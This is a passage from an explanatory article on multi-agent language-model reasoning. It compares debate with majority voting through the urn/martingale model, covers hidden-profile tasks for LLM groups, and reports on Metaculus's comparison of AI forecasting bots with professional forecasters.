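For Qwen, voting's lead over debate came entirely from two arithmetic and school mathematics benchmarks. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. For Llama, voting was ahead on both groups of benchmarks. With a larger Qwen model, the two methods were almost equal on school mathematics, with voting at 94.3% and two rounds of debate at 94.0%.

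Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling each agent as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball and puts it back, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it hears. Suppose each urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. An agent that hears five answers will hear, on average, three right and two wrong. Its urn will then hold, on average, six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so the expected probability is still 0.6. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. The theorem applies when each agent's probability equals the average among the agents it hears, as it does for identical copies that all hear each other.

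The model also suggests how debate can do harm. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-way question and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 68% of the time. If debate draws them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the team will be right only 60% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, a majority will be right only 32% of the time.

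This is consistent with Aaronson's result that each reply between Bayesians reduces the expected error. The agents in the urn model use Bayes' rule to estimate which answers their colleagues tend to give, but not how likely a colleague is to be right, so right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This assumption is questionable because a copy that made a slip may recognize a correct proof when it reads one.

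*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the question and prove that it can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected probability of a right answer rises during debate if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and the scores are higher when the answers are right. Whether debate helps therefore depends partly on how well models can judge their own accuracy.

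Choi and colleagues tried to give right answers more influence. When Qwen agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, five rounds of debate averaged 75.8% accuracy, still slightly below voting without debate. When the experimenters kept each right answer unchanged once it appeared, accuracy rose to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance.

All these experiments score answers. To test the claim that belief stays level, Choi and colleagues tracked the five agents' average accuracy, which stayed roughly flat from round to round. They also gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. With these roles, two rounds of debate reached 84.2% accuracy on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting, a hint that variety helps. Using different models should provide more variety, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that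 models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Facts that only one member knows

Copies of a model gain little from discussion if they have all read the same question. Discussion helps more when each has different evidence, and psychologists test this in people with a task called a hidden profile. Suppose three agents must choose between two sites for a warehouse. All of them know two advantages of the first site, and each knows one advantage of the second that the others don't. Each agent prefers the first site because it knows more advantages of that site, but together the agents know three advantages of the second site and only two of the first.

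*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts this task to language models. It compares a group whose members each hold part of the information with a single agent that has all of it. Since the single agent can solve the problem, a failure by the group must come from how its members communicate. The test measures the group's decision after discussion, not its members' credences. Even identical copies count as distinct members here, because each has evidence the others lack.

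The HiddenBench benchmark has 65 tasks. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models repeat many of the failures of human groups, which spend much more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one person knows. Adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't reliably help. A designer could instead have every agent list its evidence before any agent states a preference.

### Ten bots and ten professionals

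Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A gap of 0.26 therefore means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 59.8%. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, equivalent to giving that outcome about 53%. Choosing bots with a good record mattered far more than having many of them.

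According to Metaculus's account of the previous round, *FutureEval Spring Results*, the team's forecast for a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to sum to 1. For numerical questions, it averages the members' probability distributions. It chose the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

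Neither team's members were independent. In the spring round, nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4 in their systems. The professionals could read each other's forecasts and discuss them. A median suits such teams because it doesn't become more extreme when several members repeat the same evidence. But like linear and geometric pooling, it can't give separate evidence its full weight.

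The comparison measures the accuracy of forecasts, not the coherence of whatever produced them. Taking medians can make a team of coherent forecasters incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a contract. One forecaster gives the companies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and a third gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The median for each company is 0.3, so the medians sum to 0.9. Rescaling them to sum to 1 corrects this in a multiple-choice question, but if Metaculus asked about each company separately, the team would be open to a Dutch book.
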